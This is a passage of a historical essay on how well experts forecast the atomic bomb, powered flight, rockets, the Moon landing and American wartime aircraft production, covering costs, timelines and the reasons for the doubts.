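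Groves began with several methods of enriching uranium, which were meant to replace one another if any failed. By 1944 he no longer expected any single method to produce enough in time, and he was using them as stages of one process. By the spring of 1945 the thermal and gaseous diffusion plants were supplying slightly enriched uranium to the calutrons, which finished the enrichment. Together the plants had made about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by the middle of August 1945, enough for one bomb.

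### Making plutonium and finding a way to detonate it

The project made its plutonium at Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State. Fermi's first reactor had run at half a watt, while each of the three at Hanford was designed for 250 million watts. The chemical separation of plutonium required an even larger increase in scale. Glenn Seaborg's group had isolated its first weighable sample in August 1942, and Gosling describes the separation plant as a scale-up of about a billion times from the laboratory experiment. Uranium from a reactor is dangerously radioactive, so the operators worked behind thick concrete, using remote controls, periscopes and television screens.

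For plutonium, the project built a pilot plant at Oak Ridge, a small reactor with its own separation works, which started up in November 1943. It showed that the chemical process chosen for Hanford worked for extracting plutonium but not for concentrating it, and the engineers changed the concentration step in time for Hanford.

The first Hanford reactor started on 27 September 1944, ran for a few hours at a higher power than any before it, and then unexpectedly lost power until it shut down. It restarted the next day, then faded again. The cause was a form of xenon, produced as uranium splits, which absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction stopped. Once the reactor was off, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume. DuPont's engineers had added many spare fuel tubes to the design, over the objections of scientists who thought them too cautious. With more uranium in those tubes,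 the reactor could overcome the xenon. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945.

By then the original plan for using plutonium had failed. The designers had intended to detonate both uranium and plutonium with a gun that fired one piece of the material into another to make a critical mass. But some of the plutonium in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron and turns into plutonium-240, which splits on its own and gives off neutrons. In a gun, those neutrons would start the reaction while the pieces were still approaching each other, and the heat would melt them before they met. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another isotope separation plant. Measurements on samples from the Oak Ridge pilot reactor confirmed the problem, and on 17 July 1944 the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun. The first reactor at Hanford was almost complete, but nobody yet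 knew how to detonate the plutonium it would produce.

The alternative was implosion. Explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium would squeeze it from every side at once, making it dense enough to sustain a chain reaction before stray neutrons could spoil the explosion. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea at Los Alamos with little support, but could not get the metal to collapse evenly. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a much faster collapse would also be more even. To achieve this, the designers had to shape the explosives so that they focused the shock inwards, as a lens focuses light. After the plutonium gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around this problem.

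On 7 August 1944 Groves told the army's chief of staff to expect a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. He also hoped for implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945, if experiments went well. The laboratory exploded the first plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, with the force of about 18,600 tons of TNT. The uranium bomb, which nobody had tested, destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August.

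Ord finds it remarkable that two such different bombs were ready within three days of each other. He attributes this partly to luck and partly to good scheduling by managers who could spend more on whichever bomb fell behind. The first plutonium explosion came three weeks before Hiroshima, so the bombs were finished further apart than their dates of use suggest, but three weeks is still a small gap after three years of work. Ord also suggests that ignorance helped, because the scientists might have abandoned plutonium if they had known about plutonium-240 from the start.

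### Money and workers

Ord's total of $1.83 billion runs to the end of August 1945 and includes $76 million for modifying the bombers and training their crews. It comes to about $30 billion in 2016 prices. The United States spent as much on the war every nine days, and three times as much on tanks. Spending on the project peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP. (Elsewhere in the same report Ord gives a peak of 0.05 per cent. The larger figure is right, because he puts the whole project at 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP and says that just over half of the money was spent in 1944.) Gosling gives a higher total of $2.2 billion, but the itemised accounts do not support it. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) gives $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, excluding the bombers.

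The workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, not counting several thousand military personnel. That was nearly one in every thousand Americans. Turnover was high, so about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. At Hanford, DuPont interviewed 262,000 applicants and hired 94,000 to keep an average of 22,500 at work. Ord estimates the total labour at about 220,000 person-years, two-thirds of it in construction.

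The table shows where the money went. The costs come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and from Wellerstein, and the shares of the total come from Ord. The last column, also from Wellerstein, shows how much of each cost went to plant rather than daily operation.

| Item | Cost to end of 1945 | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all sites | $1,188 million | 60% | 74% |
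| of which K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | $512 million | 26% | 89% |
| of which Y-12 (electromagnetic) | $478 million | 24% | 63% |
| of which S-50 (thermal diffusion) | $16 million | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 20% | 87% |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | $64 million | 3% | 60% |
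| Bombers and crew training | $76 million | 4% | not given |

About 80 per cent of the money went into the plants that made the uranium-235 and plutonium, and 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where popular histories focus. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer similarly told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

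### How good were the forecasts?

The MAUD Committee estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was producing about a kilogram a day, enough for one 64-kilogram bomb every two months. But the uranium plants had cost at least $870 million to build, more than 40 times the estimate.

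Some of that excess came from paying for several methods and for a town to house the workers. But K-25 alone cost $458 million to build, 23 times what the committee had expected for the same process. The committee had said that the process was not unduly difficult as chemical engineering. It had assumed that existing types of gauze would serve as the barrier, which turned out to be the hardest part of the plant.

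The committee's estimate for running the plant was worse. Ord gives it as $1.4 million per bomb and puts the actual figure at $97 million, about 70 times as much. He gets the actual figure by dividing $291 million of operating costs to the end of 1945 by three bombs. Popp and colleagues report a total output of about 235 kilograms by then, enough for between three and four bombs, which would lower the ratio to about 57. Ord also takes the British plant's planned output to be ten bombs a year, whereas the committee's own summary gives it as three a month. If he divided a yearly running cost by ten, the committee's estimate per bomb was even lower than he says, and so even further from the actual cost.

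Much of this error came from the size of the bomb. The committee thought that about 10 kilograms of uranium would be enough, but the Hiroshima bomb used 64, so the committee was wrong about the physics by a factor of about six. This multiplied a separate error about the industry, because the committee's estimate of running costs per kilogram was about eleven times too low on Ord's figures.

American cost estimates were also too low, though they improved. In November 1941 a scientific committee thought isotope separation would cost between $50 million and $100 million. It actually cost nine to seventeen times that much. The plan that Roosevelt approved in December 1942 itemised $500 million for the whole programme, a little over a quarter of the final cost.

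Forecasts of how long the bomb would take were much better. The MAUD Committee thought in 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, about two and a half years later. The United States began in earnest only in September 1942 and took just under three years to build the bomb. In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt to expect bombs in the first half of 1945 at the earliest, and he was off by only weeks. The committee whose May 1941 report had disappointed Bush was also right that a bomb could not be ready before 1945.

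I think technical surprises raised the bomb's cost much more than they delayed it because Groves treated the date as fixed and the budget as flexible. In July 1943, for instance, Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as expected, and he responded by doubling the size of Y-12, the uranium enrichment plant.

### Bohr's huge factory

Niels Bohr had said in 1939 that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 without turning the United States into one huge factory. He was closer to the truth about the amount of industry needed than the MAUD Committee was. The Manhattan Project was the largest industrial project up to that time, according to Ord, and three-quarters of the money went into building a production system. But it took only 0.4 per cent of GDP and 0.2 per cent of the workforce at its peak, and its sites covered about 0.02 per cent of the country's land.

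According to Popp and colleagues, all of Oak Ridge used close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. Gosling writes that it was using a seventh by the end of the war, and other writers have repeated this. That figure would seem to favour Bohr, but it can't be right. The country generated about 270 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a seventh would be nearly 39 billion, and Y-12 used 1.85 billion in almost two years.

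Bohr would have had a much better case if the bomb had needed more uranium. Suppose it had taken ten tonnes, roughly what Frisch and Peierls's formula would have given with the American measurement of 1939. At Oak Ridge's rate of 64 kilograms every two months, producing that much would have taken 26 years. To make one such bomb in two years, the government would have needed thirteen Oak Ridges, at a cost of about $15 billion. That is around a twentieth of what the United States spent on the war, so even then the project would not have turned the whole country into a factory. But no sensible government would have paid that much for one bomb every two years.

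### Insight, labour and the centrifuge

Ord divides the work into "insight" and "grind". Insight is the sudden progress that a few very able people can make, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is the steady progress that comes from large amounts of money and less-skilled labour. He accepts that most tasks fall between the two.

Although the budget is a good measure of the project's grind, it understates the role of insight. All the scientific work, at Los Alamos and elsewhere, cost only 8 per cent of the total, because scientists were cheap to employ. But good scientists were scarce. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part, and the government could not have trained many more of the best ones before the war ended. Some were available only because Hitler had driven them out of Europe. Ord doubts that the laboratory could have mastered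 implosion in time without von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who led the work on the explosives. Dividing the work helped the project manage with the scientists it had, because the uranium bomb needed mostly labour once its plants were under construction, which freed scientists for the harder problem of plutonium.

A missing insight can also delay a project for years, almost unnoticed. In July 1939 Leo Szilard worked out within days that a reactor works best if the uranium is spaced through the graphite in separate lumps. Soviet physicists considered only an even mixture, which they correctly calculated would need enriched uranium. They put the idea of a graphite reactor aside until their spies reported in 1943 that one could work without enrichment.

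The Americans made a mistake of this kind with the centrifuge, which spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Many scientists at first thought it the best hope for separating isotopes, and it received much of the early money. But parts of the test machine kept failing because of severe vibration, and engineers estimated that a plant would need tens of thousands of machines. Gosling dates the decision to drop it to November 1942, while Popp and colleagues say late 1943.

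After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made the centrifuge work, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. They balanced the spinning cylinder on a needle, held it upright and drove it with magnets, and used a loose, damped bearing to absorb the vibration. Ord, following a 2012 article by Scott Kemp, argues that all of this relied on existing engineering. In his view, the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early, then made only small changes to it.

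Ord calls giving up on the centrifuge one of the project's only mistakes. That seems a little harsh on Groves, who had to choose in 1942 among methods that all had serious faults. Even though the parts for a working centrifuge existed, engineers might not have combined them correctly by 1945. But Groves continued with gaseous diffusion when its barrier problem looked as bad as the centrifuge's problems, and he spent half a billion dollars on that method. Having a few more engineers work on a different centrifuge would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

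## Were powered flight and spaceflight dismissed in the same way?

The doubts about aeroplanes resembled the early doubts about the atomic bomb, because in both cases good scientists ruled out a design that turned out to be unnecessary. But the Wright brothers spent only about a thousand dollars proving the doubters wrong, while the bomb cost almost two billion. The doubts about rockets were more varied. A newspaper got the physics wrong, and several experts based their analysis on the wrong rocket design. By the time the United States decided to go to the Moon, people were arguing mainly about whether the trip was worth the money.

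### Melville and Newcomb on flying machines

In December 1901 Rear Admiral George Melville, the US Navy's engineer-in-chief, wrote in the *North American Review* that confident prophecies of successful flight were "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd". He was thinking largely of whether flying machines would be useful. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2012), he said that mankind was no nearer to "a commercial solution" than when people first dreamed of flying. He also saw no basis for hopes of using flying machines in war, but was proved wrong within ten years, when an Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya on 1 November 1911. His doubts about commerce held up better. The first scheduled passenger airline, in Florida, opened in 1914 and closed within months, and the European airlines of the 1920s depended on subsidies, as Cunard's steamers had.

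Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of the time, made the more technical case. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, he argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its volume, and so its weight, eightfold, but its wing area only fourfold. Each square foot of wing then has to carry twice the load. He concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, that a watchmaker would build it, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would need a new metal or a new force.

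This law is correct. The same geometry let Brunel's larger ship carry enough coal, and Newcomb noted that it favours ships and balloons. But a wing's lift depends on its speed as well as its area. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, so the enlarged machine can carry its doubled load by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb also wrote, in his 1906 essay collection *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, that a plane moving fast enough could bear any required weight.

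The larger machine also needs more power per pound. The power required is the air resistance multiplied by the speed. If the shape stays the same, resistance rises in proportion to weight, so the machine meets eight times the resistance and flies 1.4 times as fast. It therefore needs about eleven times the power for eight times the weight, or 41 per cent more per pound. A lighter engine can make up for this, but Newcomb considered only steam and electricity. Beaty (1999), in *Re: Newcomb's paper*, a mailing-list post, recalls an analysis that found Newcomb's main mistake was failing to foresee how light petrol engines would become.

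Newcomb also assumed that the inventor would enlarge the machine without redesigning it. The telephone inventor Alexander Graham Bell objected that a builder could combine many small machines instead. Newcomb agreed, but asked how anyone would join their forces. For a large wing, he asked in 1901 for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Aluminium was already nearly light enough, at about 1.1 tonnes for a sheet of that size, but it was not nearly stiff enough. However, a wing does not have to be a metal plate. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings together with struts and wires, and the wings' total area was only about an eighth of that of Newcomb's sheet.

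The engineer Octave Chanute, who had studied most of the earlier attempts to fly, knew the same law. In the *Conclusion* of his book *Progress in Flying Machines*, he treated it as a limit on size that nobody had yet found. Without measurements of wings and engines, the law can show only that a limit exists.

Newcomb also objected that a pilot could never land. He imagined a machine travelling at several hundred feet a second, held up by speed alone, and wrote that "once he stops he falls a dead mass". But the Wrights' first aeroplane flew at about 45 feet a second. If its engine stops, a winged machine can glide, losing height to keep up its speed, and the pilot can land gently by raising the nose just above the ground. The Wrights made nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902 alone, about a year before Newcomb published this objection in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903.

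The statement that anthologies quote comes from the 1906 book, where Newcomb wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. He considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He was ruling out known methods, and he allowed that a new discovery might change the answer. But his claim was already false when the book appeared, because Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles in October 1905. In 1911 Scientific American contrasted the passage with Harry Atwood's flight from St Louis to New York, which had needed no new force or material.

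### Langley's crashes and the million-year editorial

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had already flown something much larger than an insect. In 1896 one of his steam-driven models, with wings nearly 14 feet across, flew more than half a mile. The army then paid him $50,000 for a machine that could carry a man. On 7 October 1903 the machine fell into the Potomac River straight after launch, with Langley's assistant Charles Manly on board. Langley tried again on 8 December. According to *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines*, a report from the time, the machine darted upward, made a circle and plunged into the river. Manly was unhurt.

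Langley's engine was powerful enough, producing about 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wrights' engine. But his large machine was nearly an enlarged copy of his models, which is risky according to Newcomb's law, and its frame was too weak. He also had no adequate way to keep it balanced. After watching birds soar, he had written, in a passage reprinted in *The Langley Aerodrome*, that a flying machine would need "something more than mechanical power", but he could not say what that was.

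Two days after the first crash and 69 days before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* quotes the editorial's reasoning that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings needed ten thousand, mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in one to ten million years.

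This was an unsigned joke about a public failure, and its writer had assumed the figures for birds. People often cite it as the worst forecast ever made, but it is evidence of how newspapers treated flight, not an expert's dismissal. Not every publication joined in. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article of the time, described the newspapers' comments as more regrettable than the crash.

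### What the Wrights worked out

Wilbur Wright thought other inventors were working on the wrong part of the problem. In a passage that *The Wright Brothers* reprints, he wrote that people already knew how to build wings that would lift a man and engines light enough to drive them, but not how to balance and steer the machine in the air.

The brothers explained their solution in The Century magazine in 1908. Earlier designers had tried to make a machine that righted itself, for example by setting the wings in a shallow V, but such machines kept rocking and were useful only in calm air. The Wrights had the pilot balance the machine by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more. In 1901 they found that the steeper wing sometimes sank, because its extra air resistance slowed it and it lost more lift than the angle added. They eventually fixed this with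 a movable rear rudder that worked together with the twisting.

Their gliders also lifted far less than the published tables predicted. In 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, from 165 to 308 square feet, and the lift still fell well short. Recognised authorities differed by 50 per cent on the standard figure for the pressure of a wind blowing squarely against a flat plate. The brothers stopped trusting the tables and built two testing machines, one of them a small wind tunnel. They took about 900 measurements, testing nearly fifty wing shapes at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2½ degrees. The glider they designed from the results flew as predicted.

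The Wright brothers expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found that shipbuilders had only rules of thumb. So they treated a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral, and spent months arguing about how the air would react. Their first propellers, built entirely from calculation, turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had managed. The engine was also more powerful than they expected, which let them add 150 pounds of strengthening. Newcomb had warned that fall that the pilot's 150 pounds of dead weight might prove an "insurmountable obstacle".

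On 17 December 1903 they made four flights at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

Orville recalled spending less than $1,000 in cash, including train fares. Kelly estimates in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* that the total would have been under $2,000 even if the brothers had paid themselves for their labour. Langley had received $50,000 from the army alone, and Maxim had spent $100,000 before giving up. In Ord's terms, this was a case of insight, though it also took three years of measurement and practice. More money would not have helped Langley unless he had spent it on control. The brothers benefited from other people's spending, since the makers of cars and motorcycles had already developed the petrol engine.

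Even Wilbur Wright had misjudged how close he and Orville were to flying. Accepting a medal in Paris in November 1908, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He added, in the speech as given in Aviation Quotations, that the shock of being wrong had made him avoid all prediction since. But he had not avoided it entirely. In January 1908, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by a forecast that rivals would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He noted that three well-known enthusiasts had predicted that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months, and that two years had since passed.

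The remark about fifty years rests on Wilbur's own memory, and he told it as an example of his own poor judgment. But it fits the brothers' account of 1901, when their results had badly discouraged them. Wilbur perhaps knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, yet his estimate was too long by a factor of 25.

Chanute accepted the achievement quickly. In a March 1904 review, reprinted by Today in Science History, he wrote that the Wrights seemed to have produced a successful flying machine. The newspapers took much longer. Kelly, the brothers' authorised biographer, partly blames Newcomb, whose articles editors had read. Tram passengers who had seen the flights asked a Dayton newspaper why it printed nothing about them, but its city editor took no notice. "We just didn't believe it," he told Kelly. The reporters had a better excuse than Newcomb, because when about a dozen of them came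 to watch in 1904, engine trouble kept the machine from flying more than about sixty feet.

### Goddard and the vacuum

In January 1920 the physicist Robert Goddard became famous for a paper on rockets. He had suggested sending one to the Moon with a charge of flash powder, so that astronomers could see it hit. Clark University, where he taught, has collected the headlines that followed. By February, newspapers were describing a rocket that would carry passengers to Mars.

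On 13 January the *New York Times* responded with an editorial, which *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reproduces. The editorial accepted that Goddard's rocket could carry instruments to the top of the atmosphere. But it said that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react", and that Goddard seemed to lack knowledge taught in high school.

In fact, a rocket pushes against its own exhaust. The engine throws gas backwards, and the gas pushes the rocket forwards with equal force. The surrounding air only hinders it. Goddard had already fired small charges in a vacuum chamber and measured the thrust. Of all the doubts about flight and rockets, the journalist's claim is the clearest case of calling something physically impossible because of a mistake about physics.

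The editorial was less absolute than its reputation suggests. The blog We Love Garrett Reisman (2008) reprints the ending, in which the *Times* conceded that a rocket moving fast enough when it left the atmosphere "may reach the moon". On 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off, the *Times* published a correction saying that further experiments had confirmed Newton's findings. According to StarDate, the editorial was part of the reason Goddard worked in secret for the rest of his career and published little. If so, it may have slowed American rocketry slightly.

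### Campbell's million tons

J. W. Campbell, a mathematician at the University of Alberta, knew that rockets work in a vacuum. In January 1941 he published "Rocket Flight to the Moon" in the *Philosophical Magazine*. He calculated that a rocket would have to weigh about a million tons at launch to carry one pound to the Moon and back.

His calculation depended on the rocket equation. A rocket's total change of speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Each time the required change of speed increases by an amount equal to the exhaust speed, the starting mass must be about 2.7 times larger for the same final mass. Slightly wasteful assumptions early in the calculation can therefore lead to an enormous starting mass.

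Arthur C. Clarke later pointed out that Campbell had made two extravagant assumptions, choosing a route that wasted energy and having the rocket accelerate very gently. Slow acceleration wastes fuel because a rocket climbing straight up has to burn some of it just to support its own weight, as a hovering rocket does with all of its fuel. Each minute spent doing this near the Earth reduces the speed the rocket can reach by almost 600 metres a second.

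The table shows how quickly the effects of such choices add up. It uses round numbers and an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, and ignores the weight of tanks and engines. The first three rows are illustrations, not Campbell's calculations.

| Trip to the Moon and back | Total change of speed | Launch mass for each pound returned |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's route, using the atmosphere to slow down on return | 18 km/s | 400 pounds |
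| The same, but using rockets to slow down at the Earth | 29 km/s | 7 tons |
| The same again, with half the thrust spent holding the rocket up | 58 km/s | 110,000 tons |
| What Campbell's result implies at this exhaust speed | 65 km/s | 1,000,000 tons |

Campbell's answer therefore implies a little over three and a half times the change of speed that Apollo needed, which is enough to make the rocket millions of times too heavy. The Saturn V that launched Apollo 11 weighed about 2,900 tonnes, and the capsule that came back weighed about 5, a ratio of roughly 600 to 1. Campbell's mistake resembles the one in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, where the calculation cubed an error in one input, though that error made a bomb look easier to build.

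### The V-2 and the intercontinental missile

In June 1943 British ministers met to discuss photographs of what looked like large rockets at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill on science, thought they were probably a hoax to distract from another weapon, such as pilotless aircraft. The rocket, later called the V-2, had already flown successfully in October 1942.

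British rocket specialists worked with cordite, a solid propellant. In a solid-fuel rocket the whole casing is the combustion chamber, so all of it has to withstand high pressure. A cordite rocket that could reach London from the continent would have needed a very heavy steel case, and some British estimates put the weapon at 60 tons or more. The Germans instead burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps fed the liquids from thin-walled tanks into a small, strong chamber, and the rocket weighed less than 13 tons. Cherwell had good reasons to doubt a solid-fuel rocket, but the Germans were not building one. Bohr's doubts about the atomic bomb had similarly applied to a slow-neutron design that the other side was not using.

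He was right about the pilotless aircraft, which began to hit London in June 1944, three months before the first V-2. He also had a point about value. A V-2 delivered about a ton of explosive and could be used only once, while a heavy bomber could carry several tons and usually returned.

The V-2 had a range of about 200 miles. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had helped start the Manhattan Project, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". He meant a missile that could carry an atomic bomb from one continent to another and land precisely on a target such as a city. He wished the American people would leave such a missile out of their thinking.

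*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) dates the first successful test of an intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, to August 1957. That was eleven years and eight months after Bush spoke, so it falls outside the ten-year convention. Even in that test, the dummy warhead broke up on its way down. Bush's "many years" was a defensible forecast, but his advice about what to think about was poor, because a government that wanted such a missile in 1957 had to start planning well before then.

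Bush also assumed that the missile would have to hit its target accurately and carry a bomb like those of 1945, which weighed more than four tons. By 1954 American designers expected hydrogen bombs that were much lighter and so powerful that a miss of a few miles would hardly matter. The Soviet Union planned for a heavy warhead and built a bigger rocket to carry it.

Grace argues that an observer could have predicted the intercontinental missile from the trends, since rockets were gaining speed more quickly than aircraft. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and one that can cross an ocean has to be far faster than any aircraft. The R-7 cut the time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace's point about the direction of progress is fair, but nobody in 1945 could have told from the trend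 whether the missile would arrive in 1957 or 1970.

### Woolley and the cost of the Moon

When the astronomer Richard Woolley arrived in Britain in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, reporters asked him about space travel. "It's utter bilge," he said. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, 21 months later, and people still quote his remark.

Quotations usually omit the rest of Woolley's answer. He said he did not think anybody would ever put up enough money, and that spending the same amount on telescopes would teach us much more about the universe. His prediction about government funding proved wrong in 1961, but landing on the Moon did not refute his judgement about the scientific value of telescopes.

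By then many engineers thought a Moon landing was feasible. In February 1961 a NASA committee reported that astronauts could land before the end of the decade without any new invention or breakthrough. In April Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development and now designed rockets for NASA, told the vice-president that an all-out effort could succeed in 1967 or 1968. President Kennedy asked Congress for the money on 25 May, when the United States had made only one crewed spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes.

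The engineers knew that large liquid-fuelled rockets worked, that missiles could be guided accurately, and that a person could survive an orbit of the Earth, as Yuri Gagarin had done in April. They did not know whether people could work through a week or more of weightlessness, and nobody had brought two spacecraft together in orbit. The astronomer Thomas Gold feared that a lander might sink into deep dust. The F-1 engine, five of which would lift the Saturn V, sometimes shook itself apart because its flame burned unevenly, and engineers needed years of test firings to fix the problem. Uncrewed landers showed in 1966 that the Moon's surface could support a spacecraft, and the two-man Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 showed that astronauts could work through more than a week of weightlessness and bring two spacecraft together in orbit.

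They also had to choose a route. The simplest plan was to land one large ship on the Moon and fly it home, but this needed a rocket much bigger than the Saturn V. Another was to launch the parts on several rockets and assemble them in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, campaigned for a third plan, lunar orbit rendezvous. The main ship would stay in lunar orbit while a small lander took two astronauts down and brought them back up to it.

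The rocket equation shows why this saved so much fuel. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a total change of speed of about 4 kilometres a second, so at an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, each tonne that makes the round trip needs nearly 3 tonnes of fuel. Leaving the crew's return capsule, which weighed about 5.5 tonnes, in orbit saved about 15 tonnes of fuel, a third of the mass a Saturn V could send to the Moon. But the crew had to carry out a rendezvous a quarter of a million miles from Earth, where nobody could rescue them if it failed. Many at NASA thought this reckless at first. Von Braun changed his mind in June 1962, and NASA announced its decision the next month.

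Apollo cost about $25 billion, only about a quarter more than the early estimate of about $20 billion from James Webb, the head of NASA, who had roughly doubled his engineers' figure. His estimate was far more accurate than the forecasts for the Manhattan Project. At its peak in the mid-1960s, Apollo took about 0.4 per cent of GDP, the same share as the bomb. Even though Houbolt's plan made the task smaller, NASA's programmes employed about 400,000 people, most of them at private companies, whereas the Wrights had needed little more than a bicycle workshop. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

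Most opponents of Apollo objected to the spending and did not say the project would fail. When Gallup asked Americans in May 1961 whether they would spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, 58 per cent said no. Dwight Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, said in 1963 that anybody who would spend that much for national prestige was "nuts". The landing showed that Woolley had been wrong about what governments would pay for, but it could not refute Eisenhower's objection to the spending.

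## Which doubts concerned production, and how were the targets met?

People who doubt a production target accept that the thing can be made, but question how much of it a country can produce, at what price and how soon. Richard Woolley's doubt about spaceflight was similar, because he did not question that rockets would work, only that governments would pay for them. Doubts about production have a mixed record. American aircraft factories passed a target that had looked absurd in 1940, while the synthetic rubber programme missed its target by more than half in the year that mattered most.

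### Fifty thousand aeroplanes a year

In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for factories able to build at least 50,000 planes a year, and for a programme that would give the army and navy 50,000 planes. His speech, *Address Delivered by President Roosevelt to the Congress, May 16, 1940*, set no date for either. Assembly Magazine's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II* says instead that he demanded 50,000 combat aircraft within twelve months, which would have been a far harder target.

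The United States had built only 1,800 military planes in 1938, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Expands*. Foreign orders had raised output since then, and Roosevelt told Congress that capacity had passed 12,000 a year, but actual production was lower. In July 1940 American and British officials set a tentative objective of 12,899 military aircraft by the following April, but the factories built 6,933.

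No responsible officer in the War Department had suggested anything like the 50,000 planes called for, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Air Corps had just finished studying a proposal to raise its first-line combat strength from 1,900 planes to 2,700. Fifty thousand was about as many aircraft as the country had built since the Wright brothers first flew. Even so, the best documented doubt was modest. William Knudsen, the car-industry executive whom Roosevelt put in charge of production, warned that building 50,000 planes would take two and a half years. He was nearly right, because the factories had built about that many by the autumn of 1942.

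American factories reached the yearly rate called for in the speech, building about 86,000 aircraft in 1943. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 96,318 for 1944. Some writers still think the rate was out of reach. When Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted the speech as *Ominous Days*, its editors wrote that such production "was not possible".

For much of 1940, contract terms were the main obstacle. In June Congress cut the profit limit on aircraft from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that the emergency would pass and leave them with empty factories, so they wanted to write off new buildings against tax in five years instead of sixteen to twenty. In August, seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Congress gave way in October. According to *The Army Air Forces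 in World War II*, the government eventually paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding the industry. It usually built the plants itself and let private companies run them.

Britain and France had already started the expansion. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity for aircraft engines, mostly before the American programme began, and the official history estimates that these orders brought peak production forward by as much as a year. Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later.

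The industry also had to switch to mass production. Until 1940 it built aircraft largely by hand, so two planes of the same model were never quite alike. Ford's plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows how hard the switch was. Ford planned to build a B-24, a large four-engined bomber, every hour, but by the end of 1942 it had finished only a few dozen, and people joked that the plant should be called "Will It Run?" Its engineers had made expensive steel dies, which suit a car that will stay the same for a year, but the air force kept changing the bomber as it learned from combat. Workers could not find housing near the plant, and many left soon after Ford had trained them.

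The air force and Ford dealt with the changes by freezing the design for one batch of bombers at a time and sending finished planes to separate centres for modification. Ford also moved some of the work to places where workers already lived. By the spring of 1944, three years after construction began, Willow Run was finishing about one bomber an hour. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) reports that Willow Run was one of only two of the five B-24 assembly lines still running by 1945.

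Roosevelt had raised the target again in January 1942, to 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 in 1943. The factories built about 48,000 and 86,000, so anyone who doubted the targets was right. But the count understates what the industry achieved, since a small trainer and a four-engined bomber each count as one aircraft. Total airframe weight became a better measure as heavy bombers took up more of the work, and it grew even faster than the number of planes.

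### Synthetic rubber and the critical year

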